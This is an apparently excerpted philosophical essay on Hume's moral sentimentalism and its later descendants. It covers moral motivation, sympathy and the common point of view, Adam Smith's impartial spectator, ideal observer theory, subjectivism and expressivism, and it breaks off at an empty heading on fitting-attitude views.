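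Smith objects to explaining moral motivation by a general desire to do what is right. He says a good person cares directly about a friend's welfare, and that someone who cared only about doing right, whatever it turned out to be, would have a kind of fetish. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that a person can have both concerns. Someone may begin to help a neighbour because she wants to be moral and then come to want the neighbour's good for its own sake. Her answer seems right, and it allows people to act fairly reliably on their moral beliefs without a necessary connection between moral belief and motivation.

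### Reason as a motive in its own right

Kant thought that reason is "practical in itself", meaning that a person can act on a moral principle just because reason requires it, without needing a desire as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, he held that acting from duty gives an action a special moral worth, while Hume usually treated duty as a second-best motive for people who lack the better one. If J.'s neighbour had paid him out of fondness, Hume would have found nothing missing, but Kant would have said the payment lacked this special worth.

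Kant called respect for the moral law a feeling, but one that comes from reason. PhilPapers' *kant moral motivation* reports that interpreters disagree about whether this feeling helps to move a person or merely accompanies the motive. In either case, Hume could not refute Kant by showing that people feel something whenever they act morally.

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, answered Hume in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* sets out and criticises her argument. Korsgaard distinguishes doubt about whether reason can tell people what to do from doubt about whether it can move them to do it. She argues that the second doubt has no independent force. Reasons for action must be able to move rational people, but people are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop someone from acting on a good reason, just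 as they can stop him from accepting a sound proof. So he may have a reason to follow a moral requirement even if it does not move him.

Korsgaard adds that the same thing happens with ordinary desires. A man may want to keep his teeth, know that he must see a dentist to keep them, and still not go. She calls this "true irrationality" and says that Hume cannot account for it, because he would have to conclude that the man does not really want to keep his teeth, or wants something else more. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* offers Humeans an answer by distinguishing the force a desire has at a given moment from its lasting strength. The man's fear of the drill may move him more this morning even though his desire for healthy teeth is stronger overall, and a Humean can call him irrational for acting against that stronger desire.

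Russell objects that Korsgaard can say what stops people from acting on reasons, but when they do act on them, she says only that they are rational. In the same way, dampness can explain why a log did not catch fire, but not how a flame sets dry wood alight. The comparison with proofs does not explain how reasons lead people to act, because accepting a proof does not make anyone's body move.

This is a fair complaint, though Hume is not well placed to make it. On his theory, people know only from experience that desires lead to actions, and nobody can explain the connection further. If people regularly acted on reasons without any prior desire, he would have to accept the connection between reasons and actions too. Korsgaard's greater problem is to show that reason requires morality at all. Prinz imagines a scoundrel who admits that it is inconsistent to value himself while treating others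 badly, but says he does not mind because he gains so much by it. Korsgaard can call him irrational, but Blackburn thinks that adds only rhetoric to calling him vicious.

Smith tries to keep what is right in both views by treating moral judgements as beliefs about what people would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. The fully rational self advises the actual person, taking that person's weaknesses into account. For example, a fully rational man might stay calm in a quarrel with his brother, but he would want his hot-tempered actual self to leave the room. If the actual man believes this and has no desire to leave, he falls short of his own idea of rationality, so as far as he is rational, he will come to want to leave. The belief can therefore produce a desire, though not in everyone who holds it.

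Smith's account explains why moral judgement usually motivates people and why it sometimes fails to. But the philosopher Adina Roskies objects that the claim that rational people want to do what they judge best is trivial if that is just what "rational" means. Smith's account also gives everyone the same moral facts only if all fully rational people would want the same things. Hume would have denied that they would, since he thought reason cannot choose between ultimate ends.

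John McDowell rejects the claim that beliefs are inert. He thinks a virtuous person's understanding of a situation is enough by itself to move him. A considerate host would notice at lunchtime that J. had been working since morning and would see this as a reason to lay another place at the table. The neighbour's wife knew the same facts but did not see them as a reason, and on McDowell's view she failed to understand the situation. A Humean will say that the considerate host sees the situation differently because he already cares about his guest. People's own reports don't settle this. Someone who resists a temptation may say he did it because it was right and mention no desire, but people are often wrong about their motives. *Moral judgment and motivation* (May 2012) points out that finding a desire before every normal action wouldn't settle it either, because many of Hume's opponents agree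 that the desire is there but hold that a moral belief can produce it.

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume ended his case against the rationalists by complaining that writers on morals pass from "is" to "ought" without explanation, a complaint that Reid answered. Hume thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, and it seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce it from entirely different relations.

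Most twentieth-century readers took Hume to be stating a rule of logic, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only state facts. Hare called it "Hume's Law". On this reading, a record of what people approve does not by itself imply that anyone ought to act on it. The rule assumes that factual statements are never evaluative, and Hume gave no argument for that. But "The neighbour took advantage of J." seems both to state a fact and to criticise the neighbour.

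Other readers think Hume was describing how people first discover virtue and vice. People cannot discover them by reasoning from facts alone, because they must also respond to the facts with approbation or blame. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this view, someone who has already gained moral ideas from such feelings can infer moral conclusions from facts. A woman who knows which traits people approve of may learn how a stranger treats his family and conclude that he is a good man before she feels anything about him. This reading fits Hume's practice better, since he often drew such conclusions himself. It also fits the end of the passage, where he concluded that reason does not perceive the distinction between vice and virtue and made no general claim about logic.

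## Where do moral feelings come from, and how are they corrected for bias?

If people first tell virtue from vice by feeling approbation and blame, we need to explain why they have these feelings even about strangers who can do nothing for them. As Cohon (2019) points out in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, Hutcheson was content to say that a caring God had given people a moral sense. Hume wanted an ordinary causal explanation, and he found it in sympathy, the process by which one person comes to share another's feeling. But people share their friends' feelings more readily than those of strangers, so he also had to explain why their moral judgements are not equally partial.

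### How sympathy works

Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, described a process that usually happens too fast for anyone to notice:

1. The spectator notices signs of a feeling in someone's face or conversation.
2. He infers the feeling from these signs, and so forms an idea of it.
3. He is always vividly aware of himself, and the other person resembles him and is near him. Because of this connection, some of the liveliness of his awareness of himself passes to his idea of the other person's feeling.
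4. Ideas differ from impressions only in liveliness, so when the idea becomes lively enough, it turns into the feeling itself.

A woman who sees her brother's hands shaking before an examination infers that he is afraid, and soon she is nervous too. Seeing the causes of a feeling can have the same effect as seeing its signs. Writing before anaesthetics, Hume said in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that the sight of assistants laying out bandages and heating irons would fill him with pity and terror even before an operation began.

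The third step is the most doubtful. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume had denied that anyone has an impression of a self that stays the same throughout life, so here he presumably meant people's awareness of their own bodies, feelings and histories. But he needed this step to explain why people sympathise more with those who share their family, country, language or character. He supported it with the example of men from good families who lose their money and move away to do humble work among strangers. Their relatives still despise them, but from far away, and the new neighbours who despise them are not related to them. Hume thought contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both near and related. That may be so, though such men may also want to avoid anyone who knew them when they were rich.

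### From a shared feeling to approbation

Cohon distinguishes three people in Hume's account: the spectator, the recipient who gains or suffers, and the agent whose character causes the gain or suffering. In J.'s case, the reader of the story is the spectator, J. is the recipient and the neighbour is the agent. The reader shares J.'s hurt at working all day without lunch or pay, traces it to the neighbour's meanness, and blames the neighbour.

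Strictly, the reader blames the neighbour's character. Hume counted actions only as signs of some lasting quality in the person, though better signs than words or wishes. This explains why nobody blames a man who trips on a rug and knocks someone over, but it is too strong as a general rule. Cohon imagines a good-natured celebrity who murders his wife. People condemn the murder even if it was out of character, though they also tend to conclude that he was never as good-natured as he seemed. And a severe mental illness can be a lasting quality, yet people usually do not blame someone for what it makes him do.

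Hume found that the qualities people approve of are useful or immediately agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. Generosity is useful to others, prudence is useful to oneself, wit is agreeable to others, and a cheerful temper is agreeable to the person who has it. He thought qualities useful only to their owner were especially good evidence for sympathy. When a stranger's skill in business gets him out of great financial difficulties, a spectator esteems him despite gaining nothing. Hume could explain the spectator's pleasure in the stranger's success only by sympathy. He thought the distinction between virtues and talents unimportant, so he counted this esteem as moral approbation, though many people would call it admiration for a talent.

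A spectator can share someone's pain without blaming anyone for it, as when a man breaks his collarbone in a fall. If the spectator then learns that a woman pushed the man down the stairs, he turns his attention to her and feels something new, which is blame. Hume did not say how sharing the man's pain produces blame. On his theory of causation, he only had to claim that blame regularly follows when a spectator shares someone's suffering and believes that another person's character caused it. Cohon thinks this is roughly what happens, but she gives an exception. Roland is bitterly disappointed because Abigail, who is very ambitious, worked harder than he did and won a promotion they both wanted. A spectator can share Roland's disappointment, and know that Abigail's ambition caused it, without blaming her.

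Hume could reply that the spectator also shares the pleasure of Abigail and everyone who benefits from her work. But people acquit her because she won fairly, without needing to compare all these feelings. Hume therefore has to explain why people approve of fair dealing, and he says its rules are a useful invention.

### Virtues that depend on invented rules

Hume called honesty about property, keeping promises and obedience to government "artificial virtues", because he thought they would not exist without practices that people established. People care most about themselves and their friends, and possessions are scarce and easy to take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people gradually discover that they all do better if each leaves the others' possessions alone. The practice develops without promises, as a language does, and people at first follow it out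 of self-interest.

In a large society, people no longer see that their own thefts endanger the practice. But they share the victims' uneasiness when others steal, and so they come to blame theft. They then extend this blame to their own conduct, with encouragement from parents and politicians.

Hume had another reason for thinking that honesty needs a practice of this kind. He held that a virtuous action gets its merit from its motive. Suppose an honest man repays a loan to a rich debauchee, who will only ruin his own health with the money. The honest man repays it because that is the honest thing to do, not out of self-interest or kindness. But this motive presupposes that repaying the loan is already virtuous, so the motive cannot be what first makes repayment virtuous. Hume meant the invention of property to break this circle, though interpreters disagree about how it does so.

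A theory based on sympathy must also explain why people approve of a harsh but lawful verdict, such as one that makes a poor family return a field to a rich owner. Hume thought that, taking each case on its own, ruling against the law would be humane as often as ruling for it. A spectator who approves of the verdict must therefore be sympathising with everyone who benefits from the system of law as a whole.

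Hume treated justice almost as an experiment. People strongly approve of it, and its usefulness to society is the only thing about it that could please them, so sympathy with those it benefits must be enough to produce strong approbation. Their approval of generosity then needs no other cause. Clarke would have rejected the premise, since he thought that reason shows equity to be fitting whether or not it is useful. Hume also made his account harder to defend by adding that feelings respond weakly to whatever is general and vague, because society is much vaguer than a family about to lose its field. If people approved of whatever their sympathy favoured, they would blame the judge who enforces the law against the family, but most of them think he is right even while they pity the family.

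### The common point of view

Hume considered two such objections to his own theory. The first is that people sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners, yet think the same qualities equally virtuous in China and in England. The second concerns good people who can do no good, which Hume summed up in the phrase "Virtue in rags is still virtue." A generous man in a dungeon helps nobody, so the spectator has no beneficiary to sympathise with, but still esteems him.

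Hume answered the objection about distance by arguing that people judge one another from a common point of view. They set aside their own interest and sympathise with the person they are judging and with those who have dealings with him. They do this because everyone's position is different and keeps changing, since a stranger today may be a friend next year. If each person praised and blamed according to his own position, people would constantly contradict one another and their own earlier judgements.

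Hume wrote that a man may feel more affection for his diligent and faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history. (Hume regarded Brutus, who helped kill Julius Caesar, as a great patriot.) But the man does not call the servant the better person, because he knows that he would admire Brutus far more if he knew him as well as he knows the servant. Similarly, people do not say that a beautiful face becomes less beautiful when they see it from twenty paces away.

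An example with invented numbers illustrates the correction. Suppose Anna mends an old man's roof, which does him 10 units of good. His neighbour shares eight-tenths of his pleasure and so feels 8, while a stranger who hears about it shares two-tenths and feels 2. If they praised Anna in proportion to these feelings, the neighbour would value her kindness four times as highly as the stranger would. If they both took the view of the people around her instead, they would both value it at 10.

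Now suppose Anna took the tiles from a widow, who loses 15 units. The neighbour hardly knows the widow and shares only two-tenths of her loss, so he feels 8 − 3 = 5 and approves. The stranger, equally distant from everyone, feels 2 − 3 = −1 and disapproves slightly. From the common point of view the total is 10 − 15 = −5, so the stranger's feeling is too weak but has the right sign, while the neighbour's has the wrong sign. Being closer to one party than to another can therefore lead people to the wrong verdict, whereas being equally distant from everyone concerned only weakens their feeling.

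Hume gave no such figures, and he did not claim that anyone can add up pleasures and pains this exactly. He answered the objection about the man in the dungeon by arguing that people judge a quality by what it usually does. When they consider a generous character, they easily imagine the happiness that generosity usually brings, just as they enjoy looking at a well-designed house even if they know nobody will live in it. They feel more pleasure when the generous man succeeds in helping someone, but they do not call him more virtuous, because they know his success depended partly on luck.

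Victims find it hardest to set aside their own interest. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that it is strange to say people condemn crimes against themselves out of sympathy with themselves. Collier, in *Hume's Legacy*, answers that a victim can imagine having nothing at stake and judge by the disapproval he would then feel. On this account, when J. calls his neighbour's conduct wrong, he is saying how it would strike someone in the reader's position. That is a reasonable account of what J. ought to do, but he may well condemn his neighbour without imagining that he has nothing at stake.

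### Adam Smith and the impartial spectator

Hume's friend Adam Smith (1723–1790) also based moral judgement on sympathy, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), but described a different process. As Cohon explains it, Smith's spectator imagines himself in another person's circumstances, with that person's characteristics, and feels what he thinks he would feel. He then compares this with what the other person actually feels. If the two match, he takes pleasure in the agreement, even when the feelings are painful, and this pleasure is his approval of the other person's feeling as proper. The spectator can share someone's terror of a nuclear attack, for example, but not of a mouse.

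Smith thought that people also judge merit, which takes more than agreeing with the agent. Suppose someone gives a stranded traveller a bed for the night out of kindness. The spectator shares her motive, so he can also share the traveller's gratitude, and this shared gratitude is his sense of her merit. If she had taken the traveller in only because they had the same surname, the spectator could not share her motive and would have little sympathy with the gratitude. When someone does wrong, the spectator cannot share the agent's motive and comes to share the victim's resentment.

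Smith's account explains better than Hume's how blame can be directed at a particular person. Hume thought that a passion is about whatever it makes someone think of. Cohon imagines that a man in a knitted cap lied to her. Her anger may make her think of the cap, but she is not angry with it. Smith's account avoids this problem because resentment is by its nature directed at someone who has shown ill will or disregard.

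But Smith also held that to resent someone is to want to punish him, and Cohon argues that people often judge an action wrong without wanting this. If a child dies through its parents' negligence, people may feel the parents have suffered enough and still think they did wrong. A woman who forgives her brother for stealing from her no longer wants to punish him, but she still thinks the theft was wrong. These cases seem decisive against Smith's account as he stated it. A defender would have to describe a kind of resentment that involves no wish to punish, and Cohon says she cannot offer one.

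Someone who imagines himself in other people's places may still favour his friends. Smith therefore held that people learn to judge as an impartial spectator would. This imaginary person has no stake in the matter but vividly imagines what everyone involved feels. Smith also used the spectator to distinguish receiving praise from deserving it. The impartial spectator corrects for more than distance, because he asks whether he could share the feelings of the people around the agent, whereas Hume's spectator mainly takes on those feelings. Suppose a clerk has grown so used to his manager's insults that he no longer minds them. The impartial spectator can still resent them on the clerk's behalf, because he would resent them in the clerk's place. To explain this resentment, Hume would have to say that the spectator is thinking of how such insults usually make people feel.

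The American philosopher Michael Slote argues in *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010) that the spectator shares the feelings of the agent, not those of the people she affects. On his view, when a woman cares warmly about a sick man, a spectator who empathises with her feels some of the same warmth, and this warmth towards her is approval. When an agent does not care about others, the spectator feels a chill, and this chill is disapproval. Slote's theory easily explains why nobody morally approves of a comfortable house, since a house has no feelings for a spectator to share.

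Slote's account of disapproval is less convincing. Empathy passes on the feelings a person has, and a callous man need not feel cold. He may feel nothing in particular or enjoy himself, and a man who beats his son in a rage does not feel cold. A spectator who empathised with these men would presumably feel indifference, enjoyment or rage. Slote could say that the contrast between the agent's indifference and the victim's suffering chills the spectator. But then sympathy with the victim is part of the explanation, as Hume and Smith thought.

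### Does feeling or reason make the correction?

Hume admitted that people's feelings do not always follow the common point of view. He wrote that experience teaches people to correct their feelings, "or at least" their language when the feelings are too stubborn. The stranger who hears about Anna's kindness may still feel a 2 while agreeing that it deserves a 10. Hume explained that when people blame an ancient crime as much as one committed nearby last week, they mean that they know from reflection that the ancient crime would arouse equally strong blame if it were as near and recent.

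This is an important concession. The stranger infers from experience how he would feel, and his belief may be true or false. By Hume's own definition, forming such a belief is a task for reason. So praise does not always consist in the feeling, although Hume had claimed that it did. Smith had to make a similar concession when he observed that a man in a serious mood may approve of other people's laughter at a joke without laughing himself, because he knows that he would usually join in.

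Hume tried to defend his account by saying that the "reason" which requires people to be impartial is really a calm passion. A calm passion may make people want to correct their judgements, but it can't determine how large the correction should be. Someone who wants to know the height of a distant tower still has to work it out. In the *Enquiry*, Hume himself wrote that "judgment" corrects the inequalities in people's feelings, as it corrects for distance in what they see.

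Most commentators accept that Hume meant people to correct their moral feelings in this way. Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, argues that he did not, at least in the *Enquiry*. On this reading, approbation does not vary with distance, so it needs no such correction. Once a spectator classes a quality as benevolence, which he associates with happiness, habit produces the same calm approbation whether the benevolent person lives in China or next door. Only violent feelings such as love and gratitude vary. Adopting the common point of view means only expressing the calm feeling and leaving out the violent ones. Hume wrote that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, while a man who calls someone vicious expects his listeners to agree.

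Chamberlain's reading would let Hume keep feeling as the last step in moral judgement, and it fits the example of the man in the dungeon well. But it conflicts with Hume's statement in the *Treatise* that all feelings of praise and blame vary with our nearness to the person being judged, and Chamberlain leaves open what Hume thought when he wrote that book. Like Hume's other claims about calm feelings, the reading also relies on something the spectator may not notice.

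Reason plays a large part even on Chamberlain's reading. He imagines a man whose colleague never spends money on social occasions. The man first thinks the colleague prudent and approves. Then a friend points out that the colleague takes little interest in other people, and the man decides that the colleague is selfish and disapproves. Chamberlain holds that reason only chooses the right word here and that the feeling follows automatically, but that choice settles most of what was in dispute.

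A sentimentalist can admit that people sometimes reach a moral judgement by reasoning and still hold that feeling is more basic. Someone with very cold hands knows that a lukewarm bath will feel hot to him, so he can judge its temperature by working out how it would feel to other people. He uses reason, but his standard is still how the water feels. Similarly, the stranger may reach his verdict on Anna by reasoning, but the verdict is about what people would feel if they knew her better. Hume has to give up the claim that every moral judgement is itself a feeling, but he can still claim that moral judgements depend on what people are disposed to feel.

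### Can anyone describe the standpoint without moral terms?

Hume describes the common point of view without using moral terms. The spectator sets aside his own interest, sympathises with people who have dealings with the agent, and considers the usual effects of the agent's character. If this were simply the view of a fair-minded person, Hume could not use it to explain what fairness is. People also have a practical reason to take up this point of view, because otherwise they could hardly discuss anyone's character.

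But that reason doesn't single out the standpoint Hume chose, because people could also agree with one another if they all judged everyone by the interest of the king. Hume claimed that only the interest of the person they are judging, and of those connected with him, looks the same to every spectator, but the king's interest does too. Hume's best answer is that people naturally sympathise with those whom a character affects, and the king is seldom among them. This answer contains no moral judgement, but it explains only why people take this standpoint, not why they ought to.

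It is also unclear who counts as connected with the agent. In *Of goodness and benevolence*, Hume wrote that generosity rarely extends beyond friends, family or country, and that people therefore judge a man within the "narrow circle" in which he moves. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that judging him by the largest circle would mean expecting the impossible. But suppose a slave owner is kind to his family and friends. He is a good man if only they count, but not if everyone he deals with counts, including the people he enslaves. Hume could describe the circle as everyone a man deals with without using a moral term, but the obvious reason for choosing that description is that it would be unjust to leave the slaves out, which is a moral judgement.

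The same difficulty arises when Hume says that people make allowance for "a certain degree of selfishness". If they allow for whatever degree is usual, nobody could blame a man for neglecting his children where most fathers do. Allowing only for a reasonable degree already requires a moral judgement.

Hume faced a similar problem about beauty in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He proposed that the standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense and delicate perception, have practised and compared many works, and are free from prejudice. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

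The key proves that the two men had delicate palates, even to someone who disagrees with them about the wine. We can test a moral spectator in a similar way, by checking whether he noticed that J. had no lunch and whether he owes the neighbour money, without knowing what he thinks of the neighbour. Later philosophers developed this idea into theories of an ideal observer. But such tests show only that a spectator is well informed and has nothing to gain. Two spectators who pass could still feel differently, and Hume relied on the similarity of human minds to explain why they would agree.

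Collier offers some experimental support for this similarity in the case of beauty. Richard Latto and his colleagues showed people early Piet Mondrian paintings of horizontal and vertical lines, along with versions in which the lines had been rotated to oblique angles. Participants consistently preferred the originals, perhaps because the visual system processes oblique lines less easily. Collier argues that anyone who looks at such simple patterns knows all the relevant facts about them and so counts as a qualified critic. But he acknowledges that researchers can run controlled experiments only on patterns this simple. People who agree about these patterns may still disagree about how much selfishness to excuse, even when they know all the facts and have nothing at stake.

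## Does a moral judgement report a feeling, express it, or say that it is deserved?

Suppose two readers of J.'s story know all the facts and have nothing at stake, yet one thinks the neighbour acted wrongly and the other does not. Whether they disagree, and about what, depends on what a moral judgement means. In the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that when you call an action or character vicious, you mean only that your nature gives you "a feeling or sentiment of blame from the contemplation of it". Taken literally, this means each reader is only reporting his own feeling, so they do not disagree. But Hume also made remarks that suggest other views, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four main readings of him.

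Antony Flew and Simon Blackburn hold the non-propositional reading, on which a moral judgement states no fact. It either is a feeling or expresses one, as a groan does. This fits Hume's claim that the feeling itself constitutes our praise. Some readers also support it with his argument that morals do not come from reason alone, but this inference needs caution, according to the encyclopedia, because Hume thought that some beliefs come directly from the senses and others from sympathy, rather than from reason.

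The descriptive reading takes Hume's sentence literally. It holds that a moral judgement describes what the spectator feels, or what he would feel from the common point of view. The second version fits the case of the stranger who agrees that Anna's kindness deserves more praise than he feels inclined to give.

J. L. Mackie at one point proposed a dispositional reading, on which the judgement is about the character, not the spectator. To call meanness a vice is to say that it tends to cause blame in a suitable spectator. Meanness can have this tendency even when nobody is looking, just as sugar is soluble in the packet.

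Cohon separates the feeling from the belief. On her "moral sensing" reading, a spectator who feels blame has an impression, which is neither true nor false. He then forms an idea copied from it, as he forms an idea of red after seeing red. With this idea, he can believe that someone is vicious even when he feels nothing. This reading fits Hume's theory of ideas and his comparison of vice with colours and heat. It also explains how a woman can conclude that a stranger is a good man before she feels anything about him. It fits less well with Hume's sentence about what "you mean", because the belief is about the stranger's character rather than the woman's feelings.

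Hume may never have chosen between these views, but later philosophers developed them into separate theories.

### Reporting one's own feelings

Speaker subjectivism is the view that "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if the speaker disapproves of stealing. On this view, moral statements are true or false in the ordinary way. It also explains why people who make moral statements usually have some motivation to act on them, since anyone who correctly says that stealing is wrong disapproves of stealing.

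The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore raised the main objection to subjectivism in 1912. Suppose Ann says that eating people is wrong, and Beth, who approves of it, says that it is not. They plainly disagree. But if subjectivism is correct, Ann has truly said that she disapproves of eating people and Beth has truly said that she does not, so their statements do not conflict. Beth could even say, "What Ann says is true, but eating people is not wrong." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Ann saying that her name begins with an A and Beth replying that hers begins with a B.

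The American philosopher Gilbert Harman answered that people who discuss what is wrong presuppose shared moral standards and argue about what follows from them. This describes two vegetarians arguing about oysters well, but it does not explain the disagreement between Ann and Beth, who share no standard about eating people. It also does not explain how we can disagree with someone outside the conversation, such as a cannibal who died centuries ago.

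Another answer is that Ann and Beth disagree in attitude, a notion subjectivists borrowed from their opponents. Suppose, for simplicity, that disapproval includes wanting the offender punished and approval includes wanting him left alone. Ann and Beth may then both speak truly, but they cannot both get what they want. This explains why they quarrel, but not why Ann thinks Beth's statement is false, and it still allows Beth to make her odd remark.

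Subjectivism also makes it too hard to be mistaken about morality. If conduct is wrong because I disapprove of it, I can make a moral mistake only by misjudging my own feelings, and I could correct it by better introspection. Slavery would also become right if people came to approve of it. C. D. Broad thought the correct way to describe such a change would be to say that people had become worse.

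Jesse Prinz accepts a version of the theory anyway. He holds that an action is wrong if some observer is disposed to disapprove of it and right if some observer is disposed to approve of it. Some people approve of female genital cutting and others disapprove, so on his view it is both right and wrong. Prinz could avoid the contradiction by saying that it is wrong for one person and right for another, but then Ann and Beth would again be talking about different things.

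### What an ideal observer would feel

The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a better standard in 1952. On his theory, to judge an action wrong is to believe that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under ideal conditions. He derived the observer's traits from the reasons people give for dismissing one another's moral verdicts. We discount the opinion of someone who doesn't know the facts, can't imagine what they are like for those involved, favours one side, is swayed by jealousy or some other non-moral emotion, or judges similar cases differently. The ideal observer therefore knows every non-moral fact, imagines everything vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise normal. Firth did not say whether the observer's reaction is a feeling, so only some versions of his theory are sentimentalist.

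This theory solves the problem about Ann and Beth, because one of them believes any ideal observer would disapprove of eating people and the other denies it. It also allows a whole society to be wrong about slavery. If a defender worries that the observers might change as human nature does, he can stipulate that they start from the feelings people normally have now, including a strong wish not to depend on someone else's good will.

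But the theory loses the connection with motivation that made subjectivism attractive. Richard Joyce points out that a belief about what ideal observers would feel might leave someone as unmoved as the belief that drunken Vikings would mock her. A defender could follow Adam Smith and answer that someone who believes every impartial spectator would want her to pay her debts, but has no desire to pay them, is less coherent than someone with both the belief and the desire. That is plausible if she already treats the spectator as an authority. But calling the spectator informed and impartial does not explain why she must treat him as an authority when she does not treat the Vikings as one.

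David Lewis applied the same idea to value in general. In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), first published in 1989, he proposed that values are whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He held that to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wants to be rid of his craving wants a cigarette but does not value it. Michael Smith defended a similar theory of rightness at the same symposium, but he had reservations (1989) about the kind of connection Lewis's theory establishes between value and motivation.

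Lewis asked who "we" are, which is the hardest question for both theories. Two ideal observers might disagree about a man who reports his brother's theft to the police. Both know everything about the case and have no stake in it, but the first, whose family prized loyalty, blames the man, and the second, whose family prized candour, approves. On Firth's theory, an action is right or wrong only if any ideal observer would react to it in the same way, so this action is neither. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of agreement a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's.

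A defender can accept that some moral questions have no answer, and that may be reasonable in the case of the two brothers. But if observers with different upbringings differed about most things, very little would be right or wrong. He could count only observers who resemble the speaker, but if Ann's observers are not Beth's, the two women no longer contradict each other. Or he could require the observers to be virtuous, but then he would need an independent account of virtue. Hume met the same difficulty when he tried to describe the common point of view without moral terms.

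David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks moral facts depend on feelings should prefer the feelings of an ideal observer to anyone else's. We trust a sober witness over a drunken one because the sober one is more likely to have seen what happened. If there is no moral fact apart from observers' reactions, we can't prefer the ideal observer for that reason. Hume could answer that people correct their feelings to avoid constant contradictions rather than to detect something, but that does not explain why everyone has reason to do what people approve of after correcting their feelings.

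### Expressing a feeling

In the 1930s, A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson defended emotivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than report them. Someone who says that the sun is shining expresses a belief about the weather without mentioning the belief. Likewise, when Ann says that eating people is wrong, she expresses disapproval of it without talking about herself. Emotivism therefore avoids Reid's objection that a statement about a man's conduct is not the same as a statement about the speaker's feelings. It also explains Ann's dispute with Beth, because Stevenson held that people disagree when their attitudes conflict, as when one partner wants to move abroad and the other wants to stay.

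Ayer thought that moral statements express a special ethical feeling. But moral thoughts do not all feel alike, and some hardly feel like anything. Later philosophers with this kind of view, now called expressivists, therefore identify moral attitudes by what they do in a person's life. Simon Blackburn holds that someone who thinks it wrong to pollute a river wants to avoid polluting it, thinks well of others who are averse to polluting it, dislikes those who are not, and would prefer not to be tempted himself. Allan Gibbard holds that to think stealing wrong is to think it rational to feel guilty for stealing and to resent others who steal. On his view, to think a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it, and he does not regard this acceptance as a belief.

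Expressivists can also deny that slavery would become right if everyone approved of it. Blackburn says that calling a moral view true just reaffirms it, and that calling it objectively true affirms that it does not vary with what people happen to think. Someone who says that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it is condemning slavery in that imagined society too, and an expressivist can do the same.

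### Moral words inside an argument

Expressivism explains what people do when they condemn something. But people also use moral words without condemning anything. A woman can say "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" before she has made up her mind about lying. In the 1960s the British philosopher Peter Geach turned this into an objection, using a point from the German logician Gottlob Frege that a sentence keeps its meaning whether or not anyone asserts it. The objection, known as the Frege-Geach problem, concerns arguments like this one:

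1. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. Therefore getting your brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid only if "lying is wrong" means the same in both premises. If its meaning in the second premise is to express disapproval of lying, it must mean something else in the first, where it doesn't express disapproval. The argument is then invalid, like one that uses "bank" for a riverside in one premise and for a company in the other. The theories about speakers' feelings and ideal observers avoid this problem, because on those theories "lying is wrong" states something that can be true or false wherever it occurs.

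Blackburn's remark about truth does not help, because someone who says only the first premise is not reaffirming anything about lying. In the 1980s he made a different proposal about conditionals, on which the first premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, that of disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion therefore has the combination he disapproves of.

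Someone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion contradicts himself. Having an attitude one disapproves of seems to be a different fault. A man who disapproves of envy but envies his sister has such an attitude, yet he has not made a mistake in logic.

Gibbard's later theory comes closer to explaining the contradiction. He treats moral thoughts as plans for what to do and feel in every situation, including those a person will never be in. To simplify, suppose there are only two matters to decide, whether to resent people for lying and whether to resent them for getting their brothers to lie. There are four complete plans:

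| Resent lying? | Resent getting your brother to lie? | Premise that excludes this plan |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | The first |
| No | Yes | The second |
| No | No | The second |

Someone who accepts both premises has excluded every plan but one, and that plan includes resenting people who get their brothers to lie. The conclusion follows for the same reason as in ordinary logic, where premises exclude ways the world might be. "Lying is wrong" also plays the same role in both premises, distinguishing plans that include resenting liars from plans that don't.

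The table depends on what it is to exclude a plan. Someone undecided about lying excludes no plan, whereas someone who thinks lying is all right excludes every plan to resent it. Neither disapproves of lying, so the second person must have some further attitude. An expressivist needs to say what this attitude is and why it is inconsistent with disapproval, in the way that believing the sun is shining is inconsistent with believing it is not. Gibbard takes disagreement with a plan as basic and builds his logic on it. His critics think this assumes what he had to explain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such attempts controversial, "to say the least". Gibbard's logic works if we grant him the notion of disagreement, so the objection shows only that expressivists need an unexplained kind of inconsistency to account for moral arguments, not that they cannot account for them.

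Michael Ridge tries to avoid this problem by combining an attitude with a belief. On a simple version of his view, someone who thinks lying is wrong disapproves of whatever causes more misery than happiness, and believes that lying does. The belief can be true or false, so it can be used in inferences, while the disapproval explains why he is motivated. But suppose Ann disapproves of whatever causes misery, and Beth disapproves of whatever offends her ancestors. If they disagree about whether eating people is wrong, their beliefs about it need not conflict. Ridge would then have to explain their dispute by their attitudes, as Stevenson did.

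### Feelings that their objects merit

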